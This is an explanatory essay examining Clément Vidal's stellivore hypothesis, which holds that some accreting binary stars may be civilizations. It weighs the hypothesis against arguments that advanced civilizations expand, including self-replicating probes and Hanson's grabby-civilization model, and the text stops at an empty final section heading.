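# Clément Vidal's Stellivore Hypothesis and the Assumption That Advanced Civilizations Expand

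## Two ways to rank civilizations, and the stars in question

The stellivore hypothesis is that some binary stars already in astronomers' catalogues are civilizations. In these binaries, a small, extremely dense object draws gas from a companion star. The dense object would be the living thing, and the companion would be its source of energy. Clément Vidal, a philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, first presented the idea in 2010. In *Stellivore Extraterrestrials?* (2016), he defined a stellivore as "a civilization that feeds actively on stars". He considers the question open and thinks astronomers could test the hypothesis with existing data.

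Searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) had still found nothing when Vidal and Kadian's *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature*, the latest paper on the hypothesis, appeared in 2026. Most searches have looked for radio signals. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking instead for technology, in particular the infrared glow of an artificial biosphere built around a star. Vidal cites three surveys of this kind, published between 1995 and 2014, all with negative results. The lack of evidence is odd because civilizations elsewhere could have had plenty of time to develop. According to estimates that Vidal quotes in his book *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Earth-like planets around other stars are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, give or take 0.9 billion. Vidal suggests that the evidence may already be in the data, and that astronomers have mistaken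 it for natural phenomena.

Vidal extrapolates two trends in human history, the growing use of energy and the growing control of small things, and expects a much older civilization to have followed both. A stellivore would use as much energy as a star supplies while working at very small scales. The hypothesis therefore accepts that advanced civilizations use more energy, but it questions the assumption that they must also occupy more territory.

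### Energy and smallness

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the energy scale in 1964. A Type I civilization (KI) uses about 4×10¹² watts, roughly what humanity used at the time. Type II (KII) uses about 4×10²⁶ watts, the output of the Sun, and Type III (KIII) about 4×10³⁷ watts, the output of a galaxy. Kardashev extrapolated the growth of human energy use and estimated that humanity would reach Type II around the year 5164 and Type III around 7764, dates that Vidal (2011) repeats in *Black Holes*. These dates correspond to growth of about 1 percent a year for nearly six thousand years.

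Later authors moved the bottom rung. Type I now usually means all the starlight that falls on a planet, which for the Earth is about 2×10¹⁷ watts, as *Starry Messages* (2010) notes. There is also a continuous version. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the possible traces of alien technology, write it as

K = 2 + (1/10) log₁₀(P / L☉)

where P is the power that a civilization uses and L☉ is the power of the Sun. One whole step on this index is a factor of ten billion. Humanity used 19.6 trillion watts in 2021, which gives K ≈ 0.67. By Kardashev's own figure, however, humanity was already a Type I civilization in 1964 and now uses about five times the threshold. This is why Vidal's earlier papers place humanity at about KI and the 2026 review places it well short. The discrepancy does no harm to the hypothesis, since Type II means the power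 of a star in every version.

Vidal points out in 2011, and again in the book, that Kardashev's scale measures energy, though people often read it as a scale of territory. The distinction is important to the question of expansion. People probably confuse the two because the three levels of power match a planet, a star and a galaxy. Even the review that Vidal led in 2026 pairs each type with a spatial extent: planetary for Type I, the solar system for Type II, and interstellar for Type III.

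But a civilization's power doesn't determine how much territory it occupies. In one of the human futures imagined in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), civilization spreads through the whole solar system on no more than Type I power. A civilization could also, in principle, use the power of a star without leaving a single binary. Even Type III power can come from a small region. The mass and energy flow that Vidal and Kadian list for the giant black hole in the galaxy 3C 120 imply an output of about 1.2×10³⁸ watts, three times Kardashev's figure for a galaxy. All of it comes from a region that is tiny compared with a galaxy, though the gas has to arrive from the galaxy around it.

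The other scale, published by the cosmologist John Barrow in 1998, ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. Barrow marked his types with a minus sign, from I-minus to Omega-minus, to show that they progress toward smaller things. Vidal writes them BI to BΩ.

| Type | What the civilization can manipulate | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| BI | objects of its own size | 1 m |
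| BII | genes | 10⁻⁷ m |
| BIII | molecules | 10⁻⁹ m |
| BIV | individual atoms | 10⁻¹¹ m |
| BV | atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| BVI | elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| BΩ | the structure of space-time | 10⁻³⁵ m |

Barrow put humanity at about BIV, at the beginning of nanotechnology. The levels are unevenly spaced. The first six span 18 powers of ten in length, and the step from BVI to BΩ spans another 17, a range in which nobody has yet found anything to manipulate. BΩ corresponds to the Planck length, where physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to stop applying.

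Kardashev's scale ranks civilizations by their energy use, which a telescope can in principle measure from far away. Barrow's ranks them by their skill at manipulating small things, and manipulating atoms leaves no obvious mark across interstellar distances. Vidal connects this skill to something visible through density. Gravity is so weak that manipulating space-time noticeably takes a great deal of mass in very little room, and the extreme case is a black hole. In 2011 he therefore labeled his most advanced civilizations KII-BΩ, meaning that they use the energy of a star and have technology at the scale of space-time. The 2016 paper adds Robert Freitas's scale of information processing, which counts bits per second per kilogram, but Vidal picks out his candidate stars with the other two scales.

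### Compact objects and falling gas

Vidal is interested in white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes, the very dense bodies that astronomers call compact objects. A white dwarf is what remains of a star like the Sun after its fuel has run out. The white dwarfs in Vidal and Kadian's sample average 0.78 times the mass of the Sun, and they assume a radius of 5,000 km, somewhat less than the Earth's. A neutron star is the collapsed core of a heavier star. It typically has 1.4 times the mass of the Sun in a ball about 20 km across, which makes it about as dense as an atomic nucleus. A black hole is denser still, and nothing that crosses its boundary, the event horizon, can get out. The black holes in the sample average about eight solar masses.

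A compact object on its own mostly cools and fades or, if it is a black hole, gives off practically nothing. A close companion star can change this by supplying it with gas. Each star in a binary has a drop-shaped region around it, the Roche lobe, within which its own gravity holds its gas. The two lobes touch at one point between the stars, the Lagrangian point L₁, where the forces on a parcel of gas cancel. If the companion swells or the orbit shrinks until the companion fills its lobe, gas spills through L₁ towards the compact object. Some companions also lose gas in a wind, and the compact object captures part of it.

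The two stars orbit each other, so gas that leaves through L₁ has sideways motion and misses the compact object, which is a small target. The stream goes around the object, runs into itself and settles into a rotating disc. Inside the disc, the inner gas orbits faster than the gas just outside it. Friction between the two transfers angular momentum outward, so the inner gas sinks and heats up. Astronomers call this whole process accretion. The details are difficult because they depend on turbulence and viscosity, which Vidal described in his book as still poorly understood. In some white dwarfs, known as polars, no disc forms because a strong magnetic field channels the stream along its field lines to the surface.

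Falling gas releases energy for the same reason that falling water does, except that the drop is far deeper. A kilogram of gas that comes from far away and ends at distance R from the centre of a mass M gives up an energy of GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the energy contained in the gas itself, which is c² per kilogram, gives the efficiency of the process, as Vidal and Kadian write it:

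η = GM / (c²R)

For a given mass, a smaller object releases more energy from the gas that falls toward it. A typical white dwarf has an efficiency of only 0.00023. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.007, about thirty times more, so on a white dwarf the gas can release more energy by fusing after it lands than by falling. For neutron stars, astronomers usually take the efficiency to be about 0.1, which is fourteen times that of fusion. A black hole has no surface for the gas to strike, so the only energy that escapes is what the gas radiates before it reaches the horizon. Even so, the efficiency is about 0.06 if the black hole does not spin and can exceed 0.4 if it spins as fast as possible. Only matter-antimatter annihilation is more efficient, and in Vidal's account this efficiency is the main attraction of black holes as power plants.

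### Which binaries qualify

Most binaries do not have a steady flow of gas from one star to the other. In 1955 the astronomer Zdeněk Kopal classified binaries by how far the two stars fill their Roche lobes. In a detached binary, both stars stay inside their lobes and no gas passes between them. In a semi-detached binary, one star fills its lobe and loses gas to the other. In a contact binary, both stars overfill their lobes and touch, and they often then share a single envelope and exchange gas rapidly until the exchange ends. Vidal compares detached binaries to two stones and contact binaries to a forest fire. He sees a possible metabolism only in semi-detached binaries, where gas keeps flowing without a runaway exchange.

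He then narrows the group in two ways. The binary must expel some of its gas into space slowly enough to survive, which rules out a white dwarf that blows itself apart as a supernova. Its accretion must also switch on and off. Vidal and Kadian therefore set aside nova-like variables, which are white dwarfs that accrete steadily, and use them as a comparison group. They also exclude the roughly two thirds of accreting neutron stars and black holes that are steady, though they note that a source may only seem steady because astronomers have watched it for a few decades.

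When the compact object is a white dwarf, the binary is usually a cataclysmic variable, named for its sudden outbursts. In a nova, gas that has piled up on the white dwarf ignites and throws off a shell of material. In a dwarf nova, the disc brightens for a while without an explosion. The white dwarf survives in either case, and the build-up begins again. When the compact object is a neutron star or a black hole, the deeper fall heats the gas enough to shine in X-rays, and the system is called an X-ray binary. Many neutron stars in these systems also flare in short nuclear bursts. X-ray binaries that shoot out narrow jets at close to the speed of light are called microquasars. Specialists talk of a "binary zoo", and Vidal and Kadian's overview has fifteen overlapping labels for accreting white dwarfs alone.

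In 2016 Vidal estimated that about 1,000 known binaries have a dense body accreting from a companion. He got this rough figure by adding 472 cataclysmic variables, some 400 X-ray binaries, about 144 fast-spinning pulsars with companions and around 20 microquasars. He warned that the lists overlap and that not every cataclysmic variable is a candidate stellivore. The pulsars fit this description least well because, on the standard account, most of them finished accreting long ago.

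### From Star Maker to stellivores

In the book, Vidal quotes Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) as a precedent for drawing energy from binary stars, according to Paul Gilster's *A Test Case for Astroengineering* (Centauri Dreams, 2014).

Vidal's own version began with black holes. He gave a talk on them at a Royal Society centre in October 2010 and developed it into a 2011 paper. In the paper, he argued that black holes attract intelligence because they offer energy, computing power and much else. He pointed to 18 known binaries in which a black hole accretes gas from a star, and suggested that some might be KII-BΩ civilizations. He mentioned white dwarfs and neutron stars only briefly, as possible homes of less advanced civilizations.

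*The Beginning and the End*, which Motherboard describes as Vidal's PhD thesis, appeared online in 2013 and from Springer in 2014. In it he introduced the word "starivore" and widened the definition to cover a white dwarf, a neutron star, a black hole or even a planet, which he treated as a primitive form that takes gas from its star slowly. The 2016 paper in *Acta Astronautica* leaves planets out. The wider definition brought in far more candidates, but it fits the Barrow scale less well. Taken to its end, the scale leads to black holes, whereas the largest group in Vidal's 2016 count is white dwarfs, the least dense of the three compact objects.

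The 2016 paper also changed the name from "starivore" to "stellivore". Vidal had originally joined the English "star" to a Latin ending so that the word would resemble "carnivore", and he now replaced "star" with the Latin *stella*. Two years earlier, readers of Centauri Dreams had complained about "starivore". They suggested "astrovore" and "stellavore", and one proposed "stellivore". In his footnote on the change, Vidal mentions only the Latin, not the readers' suggestions.

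## Vidal's case that some binary stars are civilizations

Vidal makes two arguments for stellivores. The first extrapolates the history of human technology along the Kardashev and Barrow scales. The second starts from how living things handle energy and looks for the same pattern among the stars. He presents the arguments as independent, and both lead to the same group of binaries.

### More power, smaller machines

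The argument from the two scales starts with energy. A civilization can use energy for anything, so Vidal thinks one can extrapolate the growth in its use without knowing what the energy will be for. The obvious source in the Solar System is the Sun, which holds 99.8 percent of the system's mass and, since mass is equivalent to energy, 99.8 percent of its energy. Engineers have speculated about mining gas from a star, which they call star lifting. Vidal adds a second motive for doing this. In about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and end life on Earth, and a lighter Sun would last longer.

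The other trend is toward small things. Small devices are cheaper to make and test than large ones, are easier to control, and use less energy, and the speed of light hardly slows them down. There is also more room to go smaller than to go larger, since 35 powers of ten separate a human being from the Planck length and only about 27 from the whole observable universe. In his book, Vidal writes that a 256-gigabyte memory card the size of a postage stamp impresses him more than the pyramids of Egypt.

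A civilization that followed both trends would draw the power of a star into something very small and dense. Vidal points out that astronomers already know of such systems, about 1,000 by his rough count in 2016. His 2011 paper also ranks the compact objects, from white dwarfs for young Type II civilizations to black holes for the most advanced.

Vidal's argument extrapolates from a single species. He admits that this is Earth-centric and answers that life on Earth is the only example anyone has. That is a fair reason for starting with humans, but it doesn't make the trends any more reliable. The Sun's power output is about 20 trillion times humanity's rate of energy use in 2021. A civilization might also see no need to use that much energy. Vidal cites David Criswell's estimate that star lifting could sustain a civilization at Type I power for up to two million times the present age of the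 universe.

A less obvious difficulty is that small things aren't necessarily dense. The memory card holds so much because its features are tiny, but its silicon is no denser than ordinary rock, while a typical white dwarf has a density of about 3 tonnes per cubic centimetre. Density becomes relevant to the argument only near the far end of the Barrow scale, where a civilization would work with nuclear matter, as in a neutron star, or with space-time, as in a black hole, and no level of the scale corresponds to white dwarfs.

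On the standard account, accreting binaries form naturally as stars age, so astronomers would expect to find them whether or not any civilization existed. Their match with the two trends gives Vidal a reason to look at them but does little to raise the odds that anyone lives there.

### Why a civilization might want a black hole

The most speculative part of Vidal's case is his account of what an advanced civilization would do with a black hole, and he invites readers who dislike speculation to skip it. His argument from the two scales does not depend on that account, since it assumes only that technology keeps advancing toward the limit of the Barrow scale, for whatever purpose.

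Vidal's reasons involving energy include the efficiency of accretion and the physicist Roger Penrose's 1969 demonstration that one could extract energy from a black hole's spin by dropping matter in along the right path. Other reasons concern computing. Freitas's scale of information processing has a maximum of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, compared with about 10¹³ for a human being. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that a computer working at the physical limit would be a black hole, and that the historical growth in computing power, if it continued, would reach that limit by 2205. On this view, the black hole is mainly a machine powered by its companion star.

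The last reason is survival, since stars burn out and eventually new ones will stop forming. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilization could last forever by hibernating and using the slow passage of time near a black hole. Vidal notes that this fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, although Dyson later thought that analog computers might solve the problem. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes produce new universes, and Vidal makes the more radical suggestion that civilizations could create universes this way on purpose.

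These reasons vary widely in quality. Penrose's process follows from general relativity, whereas nobody has evidence that black holes make universes. Lloyd's computer also has a practical drawback, because its results stay behind the horizon except for anything that leaks out in the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take some 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate that way.

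### Would efficient civilizations disappear?

John Smart, a futurist who founded a research community with Vidal in 2008, expects the inward trend to end with civilizations leaving the visible universe. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he argues that all sufficiently advanced civilizations retreat into ever denser and smaller forms until they reach something like a black hole. Smart (2021) sums up the idea in *The Goodness of the Universe* as "our destiny is density". He compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which passes through predictable stages, and considers a civilization that stayed in ordinary space a rare developmental failure.

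Smart's hypothesis would explain why searches have found nothing, and astronomers could test it. If it is right, radio leakage from a young civilization should stop when the civilization begins to retreat. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilizations have had longer to leave.

Growing efficiency could also make Vidal's search harder, because civilizations might come to prefer small black holes that emit almost nothing. Vidal compares finding one to spotting nanotechnology on the Moon from the Earth. He replies that efficiency and energy use have risen together throughout human history. A civilization with scarce energy has to economize, but one with plenty can become more efficient and still use more energy. In the book he adds that no computer can avoid waste entirely, because erasing information releases heat.

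The two have risen together in the past, but they may not always do so, and a little heat from erased memories would be far harder to see than an X-ray binary. Still, Vidal is looking for only a few visible civilizations, whereas Smart's explanation of the silence fails if even a few stay visible for long.

### Stars with a metabolism

The second route does not rely on technology. Life elsewhere might not need carbon or water, so Vidal looks for what any living thing would need. He begins with thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and distinguishes three kinds of structure. A crystal is at equilibrium and needs nothing to stay as it is. In the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals in a closed vessel pulses for a while, then stops as its ingredients run out. A living thing stays far from equilibrium as long as matter and energy keep flowing through it.

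It also controls the flow, just as an animal eats neither too little nor too much. Vidal bases his filter for binaries on these requirements. A candidate must take in gas, lose some of it as waste, survive the exchange, and switch its accretion on and off.

This list does not include the requirement of a compact object, which comes from the Barrow scale. An ordinary star that takes gas from its neighbor and loses some of it to space could also pass the thermodynamic test. The two arguments are therefore less independent than Vidal suggests.

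The argument then depends on whether the switching is controlled. In the book, Vidal imagines a hiker at a quiet waterfall that suddenly surges, stops and surges again, at intervals that are regular but not quite predictable. Melting ice could be the cause, or someone upstream could be opening a dam. He grants that the thermodynamic criteria can't settle the question, since a refrigerator or a candle also meets them.

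### Miller's twenty subsystems

Vidal turns to James Grier Miller's *Living Systems* (1978) for a stricter test. The book is an attempt to describe everything alive, from cells to societies, in the same terms. Miller held that every living system has 19 critical subsystems, and Jessie Miller added a twentieth, the timer, in 1990. Two of the twenty, the reproducer and the boundary, handle matter, energy and information. Eight others handle only matter and energy, and the remaining ten handle only information.

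In 2016 Vidal matched six of the twenty to features of accreting binaries. Vidal and Kadian now put the number at "up to 10".

| Subsystem | Function | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | holds the system together and admits or excludes things | atmosphere, crust or event horizon |
| Ingestor | brings in matter and energy | accretion |
| Storage | keeps reserves | accretion disc |
| Extruder | expels products and waste | novae, bursts and jets |
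| Converter | turns inputs into usable forms | difference between the gas taken in and the gas thrown out |
| Motor | moves the system or its parts | high speed of some binaries |
| Supporter | keeps the parts in position | orbit and magnetic field |
| Distributor | carries inputs to each part | expected, but not yet observed |
| Timer | coordinates processes in time | fast-spinning pulsars, which can also serve for navigation |
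| Reproducer | makes similar systems | new universes born in black holes |

Vidal and Kadian consider the first four clear, but a mountain lake has all four too: a shore, streams that feed it, stored water and an outlet. The total reaches ten only if we count the distributor, which nobody has seen, and the reproducer, which they call the most speculative of all.

The case for a converter depends heavily on interpretation. When a white dwarf erupts as a nova, the gas it throws off contains more heavy elements than the gas it took in, and the explosion isn't hot enough to have made them. Most astronomers think the incoming gas mixes with material from the white dwarf. Vidal and Kadian suggest, as an alternative, that the heavy elements are waste from fuel that did useful work. Mixing would supply these elements because most white dwarfs consist largely of carbon and oxygen, whereas the waste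 explanation requires machinery for which there is no separate evidence.

Vidal and Kadian concede that the information subsystems are "crucially missing", apart from the timer. Nobody has identified parts of these binaries that sense, remember or decide. Vidal suggests in the book that outsiders may be unable to find such parts without making contact. He also argues that a living thing can lack a subsystem, as a mule lacks a working reproductive one. But a mule still has a brain, while the binaries are missing the subsystems that would control the flow of gas.

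Another problem is that the matches come from different kinds of objects. The jets come mostly from black holes, the timekeeping from pulsars and the odd chemistry from white dwarfs. Vidal compares astronomers to a butterfly that lives for one day and has to study human beings. It would learn more by flying over a city and seeing people of every age than by following one person. This works for the butterfly because people belong to one species and grow from one stage into the next. Vidal also has to show that white dwarfs, neutron stars and black holes are related in that way.

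A deeper, logical problem is that Miller compiled his list from things everyone already agreed were alive. Even if every living thing has the twenty subsystems, something with ten of them need not be alive. Vidal and Kadian accept that no number of unexplained features would prove the hypothesis. They want researchers to model the binaries as living systems and test whether those models predict more than the astrophysical models do. So far, Vidal and Kadian have mostly interpreted the observations after the fact.

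### How a stellivore could begin

Vidal gives three possible origins for stellivores. In the "power station" version, a civilization finds a binary that formed naturally and taps it, as people build a hydroelectric plant at a waterfall. In the "separate path" version, life arises directly at the scale and temperature of stars, without passing through ordinary chemistry. In the "developmental path" version, life starts on a planet like the Earth and develops into life in a compact object.

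Vidal prefers the developmental path. He dislikes the power station because the inhabitants would have to live somewhere else, perhaps on a planet, and send the energy there. A separate origin seems to him to conflict with cosmic evolution, since complex life would have to organize itself at high energies from the start. If the binary is a power station, Miller's list should not be applied to it, because the operators would be alive and the star would be their equipment. If stellar life arose separately, the history of human technology is no guide to it. Vidal can use both of his arguments only for the developmental path, but that path also requires the most extraordinary transformation.

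Vidal illustrates it with an imagined future of the Earth. Humanity's descendants cover the planet with solar panels and still want more energy, so they move the Earth closer to the Sun. The heat forces them to replace organic chemistry with something tougher. When sunlight is no longer enough, they start pulling gas from the Sun and become stellivores. Vidal continues the story in the book, where the Sun eventually runs out and the descendants travel to another star. The Earth, by now as dense as a white dwarf, forms a binary that looks like a cataclysmic variable.

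Some of these steps would provide less energy than they seem to. At a tenth of its present distance from the Sun, the Earth would catch a hundred times as much sunlight, but that is still only about one 20-millionth of the Sun's output. Falling gas wouldn't help much at first either. A kilogram that falls to the Earth from far away releases about 60 million joules, roughly half of what burning a kilogram of hydrogen yields. The first stellivores would have to fuse the gas, and accretion would become a worthwhile energy source only once their home was enormously heavier and more compact.

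That growth is itself a problem, because an average white dwarf in Vidal and Kadian's sample has about 260,000 times the mass of the Earth. Vidal answers that a civilization could consume one or several stars over billions of years. But white dwarfs also eject gas. Vidal and Kadian cite a 2026 study by Bradley Schaefer in which the white dwarf T Pyxidis ejects more than eleven times as much material as it accretes. They take this as a sign of self-preservation, since a white dwarf that loses mass won't explode as a supernova. But this loss is the opposite of the growth that the scenario requires.

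To support the possibility of life in such a place, Vidal cites the 2012 discovery of a kind of chemical bond that exists only in very strong magnetic fields, like those of some white dwarfs. The bond shows that these fields permit unfamiliar chemistry, but it is only weak evidence that they permit life.

### Why not build a Dyson sphere?

A civilization could draw power from a star without consuming it by building a Dyson sphere, a surrounding set of collectors that would capture all of the star's light. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin suggested to Vidal that the builders of a Dyson sphere would be more advanced than a stellivore, which lets an enormous amount of energy escape into space.

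Vidal replies in the book that a Dyson sphere is passive. It waits for light as a plant does, whereas a stellivore goes after its food like an animal and can take as much as it needs. The sphere would also give up the benefits of working at small scales. If it were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross it. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* gives the typical separation of the stars in an accreting binary as about a million kilometers, which light covers in about three seconds. Vidal also observes that nobody has found a Dyson sphere, while astronomers see accreting binaries every day. This last point is weak, since nobody disputes that the binaries exist.

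In the book, Vidal left open which method would yield more energy. A sphere can't collect more energy than its star radiates, and *Projections of Earth's technosphere* names stellivores as a possible way past that limit. Vidal and Kadian's figures for the neutron star Aql X-1 imply a power of about 500 Suns while it is accreting. Over its lifetime, the Sun will radiate less than a thousandth of the energy in its mass. A neutron star that swallowed the same mass with 10% efficiency would release about 150 times as much as the Sun, but a white dwarf that relied on falling gas alone would release only about a third as much as the Sun.

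Brin's objection about waste still holds despite these figures. Astronomers infer a neutron star's accretion rate from its X-rays, so the figure of 500 Suns measures escaping energy. Any civilization must eventually shed heat, but X-rays could still do a lot of work, and the builders of a Dyson sphere would use starlight until only faint infrared heat was left. A stellivore would also use up its star sooner. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years in total, but if Aql X-1 accreted continuously, it would consume a star of the same mass in less than 3 billion.

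## Would civilizations that develop inward still expand?

A stellivore could use the power of many Suns without occupying more than one binary. People who expect advanced civilizations to expand can accept this. They argue that expansion takes few resources, and that a single civilization that chose to expand would transform a region vastly larger than its home.

### Probes that copy themselves

A civilization could expand with little effort if machines did the work. A self-copying probe would fly to another star, build more probes from material it mined there, and send them on. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that a civilization could explore the disc of the galaxy in 50 million to one billion years, even at speeds well below that of light. The Milky Way is much older, at about 13 billion years. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from the absence of visitors that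 humanity is alone.

Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), extended the argument to other galaxies. In their plan, a civilization surrounds its star with solar collectors and uses the power to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe copies itself and settles the galaxy it reaches. The collectors would need about six hours to gather enough energy for all the launches, hence the title. Armstrong and Sandberg think humanity could probably do this in the foreseeable future.

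The plan relies on machines that nobody has built, which would have to survive collisions with dust, slow down on arrival and then reproduce from raw rock. But if it is feasible, the silence becomes harder to explain, because civilizations in millions of other galaxies could also have reached us by now. According to a comment on the paper in SciTechDaily, any theory in which civilizations stay at home requires that none of them, across billions of galaxies and billions of years, ever chose to expand.

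Vidal and colleagues reply to Hart and Tipler that astronomers have barely searched. A civilization traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, and its probes might still be in the solar system, unnoticed. This reply works well for small probes but less well for civilizations that would visibly rebuild whole galaxies.

Writers on artificial intelligence give a more general reason to expect expansion. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in later work, that an artificial agent with almost any open-ended goal benefits from acquiring resources. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips can both do more with extra matter and energy, so both have reason to acquire them even if neither values territory. The argument is weaker for goals that an agent can finish, since an agent built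 only to keep one city comfortable would need some reserves but not the resources of a galaxy. The argument also leaves open whether the agent would spread out or bring the material home to one dense object.

### Hanson's model of grabby civilizations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modeled what would happen if some civilizations expanded. A "grabby" civilization in their model spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the volume it holds, and lasts until another one displaces it. Quiet civilizations don't expand this way.

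One of the model's three parameters is n, the number of "hard steps" that life is assumed to pass on the way to a technological civilization. Each step is so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history, including how soon life appeared and how long the planet will remain habitable. Their middle value is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. At n = 6, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64.

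Another parameter, the timescale k, sets how often grabby civilizations arise. The chance that one has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is

P = (t / k)ⁿ

unless another grabby civilization has already taken the region. To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. The last parameter is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the fact that nobody has seen such a civilization.

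The timing of humanity's appearance is also the main evidence for the model. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear late. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain why humans are so early. In the model, they soon fill the universe, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have arisen before then.

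This puzzle depends on small, long-lived stars having habitable planets. Their planets may lose their atmospheres or be hit by violent flares. Hanson and colleagues answer that these hazards would resolve the puzzle only if they ruled out small stars almost entirely, and that ocean worlds would escape most of them. But if planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, their calculation with n = 6 puts humanity in about the earliest 11 percent, which is not very surprising.

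If the model is right, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Vidal does not appear to have answered either this model or the argument about artificial agents. The 2026 review he led describes the work of S. Jay Olson, whose model of expansion Hanson and colleagues simplified, but it cites neither their paper nor Armstrong and Sandberg's. Comparing the two views therefore means drawing on separate literatures.

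### When the companion star runs out

Vidal and Kadian do not calculate how long a stellivore's food would last, but their data make this easy to do. The 30 neutron stars in their sample take in 9.93×10¹³ kilograms of gas per second on average. A companion with the mass of the Sun would therefore last

(2×10³⁰ kg) / (9.93×10¹³ kg/s) ≈ 2×10¹⁶ s ≈ 630 million years

However, two very bright sources, GX 17+2 and Cygnus X-2, account for about 60 percent of the total. At the median rate, the same companion would last about 2 billion years. Astronomers also measured these rates while the neutron stars were active, and Vidal's candidates must switch off for part of the time. A candidate that accreted at the median rate for a tenth of the time could live on a Sun-like star for 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. Many companions are lighter than the Sun, which shortens these times.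 Stellivores must eventually move on, but some would not have needed to yet.

Stellivores that move from star to star would be nomads. Their territory would change without growing, so they wouldn't be expanding in Hanson's sense. At the average rate, a stellivore would use up about 16 Sun-like stars in 10 billion years. A thousand of them would use up 16,000, or one star in every six million in our galaxy.

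Stellivores would still gain mass from the stars they consume. In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal puts the maximum mass of a neutron star at 3 to 4 times that of the Sun. A typical neutron star that kept all the gas it took in would reach that limit after consuming about two Sun-like stars, then collapse into a black hole. This fits his idea that stellivores progress to denser forms, but a neutron-star stellivore would have to eject most of the gas or survive the collapse.

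Reproduction would matter much more than movement. If each stellivore made one copy of itself every 630 million years, and each copy found its own star, one stellivore would become a thousand in about 6 billion years. Matching the number of stars in the galaxy, 100 billion, would take 23 billion years. If copying took 10 million years instead, the same growth would take less than 400 million years, ignoring travel, and the stellivores would run out of stars. If they reproduced by making new universes, as Vidal and Kadian suggest, their offspring would not compete for stars in this one. But a civilization that could turn its home into a compact object could presumably build a second one, and the hypothesis does not explain why it wouldn't.

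### Starlight and mass as limits to growth

Jacob Haqq-Misra, Vidal and George Profitiliotis separate growth in energy from growth in territory in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They compare a civilization's annual energy use, E, with the radius, R, of the region from which it can draw resources. A line fitted to Kardashev's types gives what they call the luminosity limit, the most energy that starlight can supply:

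E ≈ 10¹³·⁴ × R¹·⁵

with E in joules per year and R in metres. Their ten imagined futures for the Earth all fall below the line. A stellivore could rise above it by consuming a star's mass, and its own limit would be the total mass within reach, multiplied by c².

The formula is only a rough guide. A Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would collect about 8,000 times as much energy from sunlight as the formula allows. The paper's energies for stellivores are also about a thousand times higher than Vidal and Kadian's accretion rates imply. At their average rate, a neutron-star stellivore that roams a star cluster ten light-years in radius would use less than 4 percent of the energy the formula allows for a region that size, whereas the paper places it above the luminosity limit. A civilization that collected starlight throughout the cluster could have far more power than a single roaming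 stellivore.

A civilization might become a stellivore by either of two routes. On the early route, it feeds on its own star before it spreads, then moves on like a hunter-gatherer. On the late route, it first spreads across the galaxy using modest power, leaves backup copies of itself around other stars, and only then starts to consume them. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis compare this later kind of civilization to a farmer. They don't claim that either route is likely, but the late one requires the expansion that stellivores seem to make unnecessary. A follow-up from November 2025, also called *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, accepts that some civilizations might put energy ahead of territory, but warns that these civilizations may have little continuity with present-day Earth.

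### One exception is enough

Even if most civilizations turn inward, some may still expand. Hanson and colleagues stress that a tiny minority could have a vastly disproportionate effect, because the civilizations that expand end up holding most of the universe. This process depends little on individual motives. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have repeatedly spread into empty territory when it offered resources, and the groups that spread left more descendants.

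Vidal and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They point out that the argument from galactic exploration needs only one civilization to attempt it, and they say the same of Olson's model. They also take Type III civilizations seriously, but suggest that some might gather at the centre of a galaxy. They cite a proposal to put collectors around the giant black hole there, which could supply as much energy as smaller swarms around 10 percent of the galaxy's stars.

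Turning inward might even make expansion more attractive. The average neutron star in Vidal and Kadian's sample releases as much power as 2,300 Suns, so it would release the energy needed for Armstrong and Sandberg's launches in less than ten seconds. Each additional star would also be worth more to a stellivore than to a civilization that only collected its light. A stellivore might also want a second star because, as Vidal points out, energy use can rise along with efficiency, an idea he and his colleagues trace to the economist William Stanley Jevons.

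Uniform behavior would be easier to understand if something enforced it. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) suggests that selection on a cosmic scale might eliminate species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species might stay hidden out of caution. A stellivore would be bright but might escape notice by passing for an ordinary binary star. But an enforcer would itself need to be widespread to reach every expanding civilization before that civilization grew too large to stop.

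Vidal could also hold that the inward trend has no exceptions. Then there would be no grabby civilizations and no deadline, and he would need another explanation for why humanity appeared so early, such as small stars being poor places for life.

### What a thousand stellivores would imply

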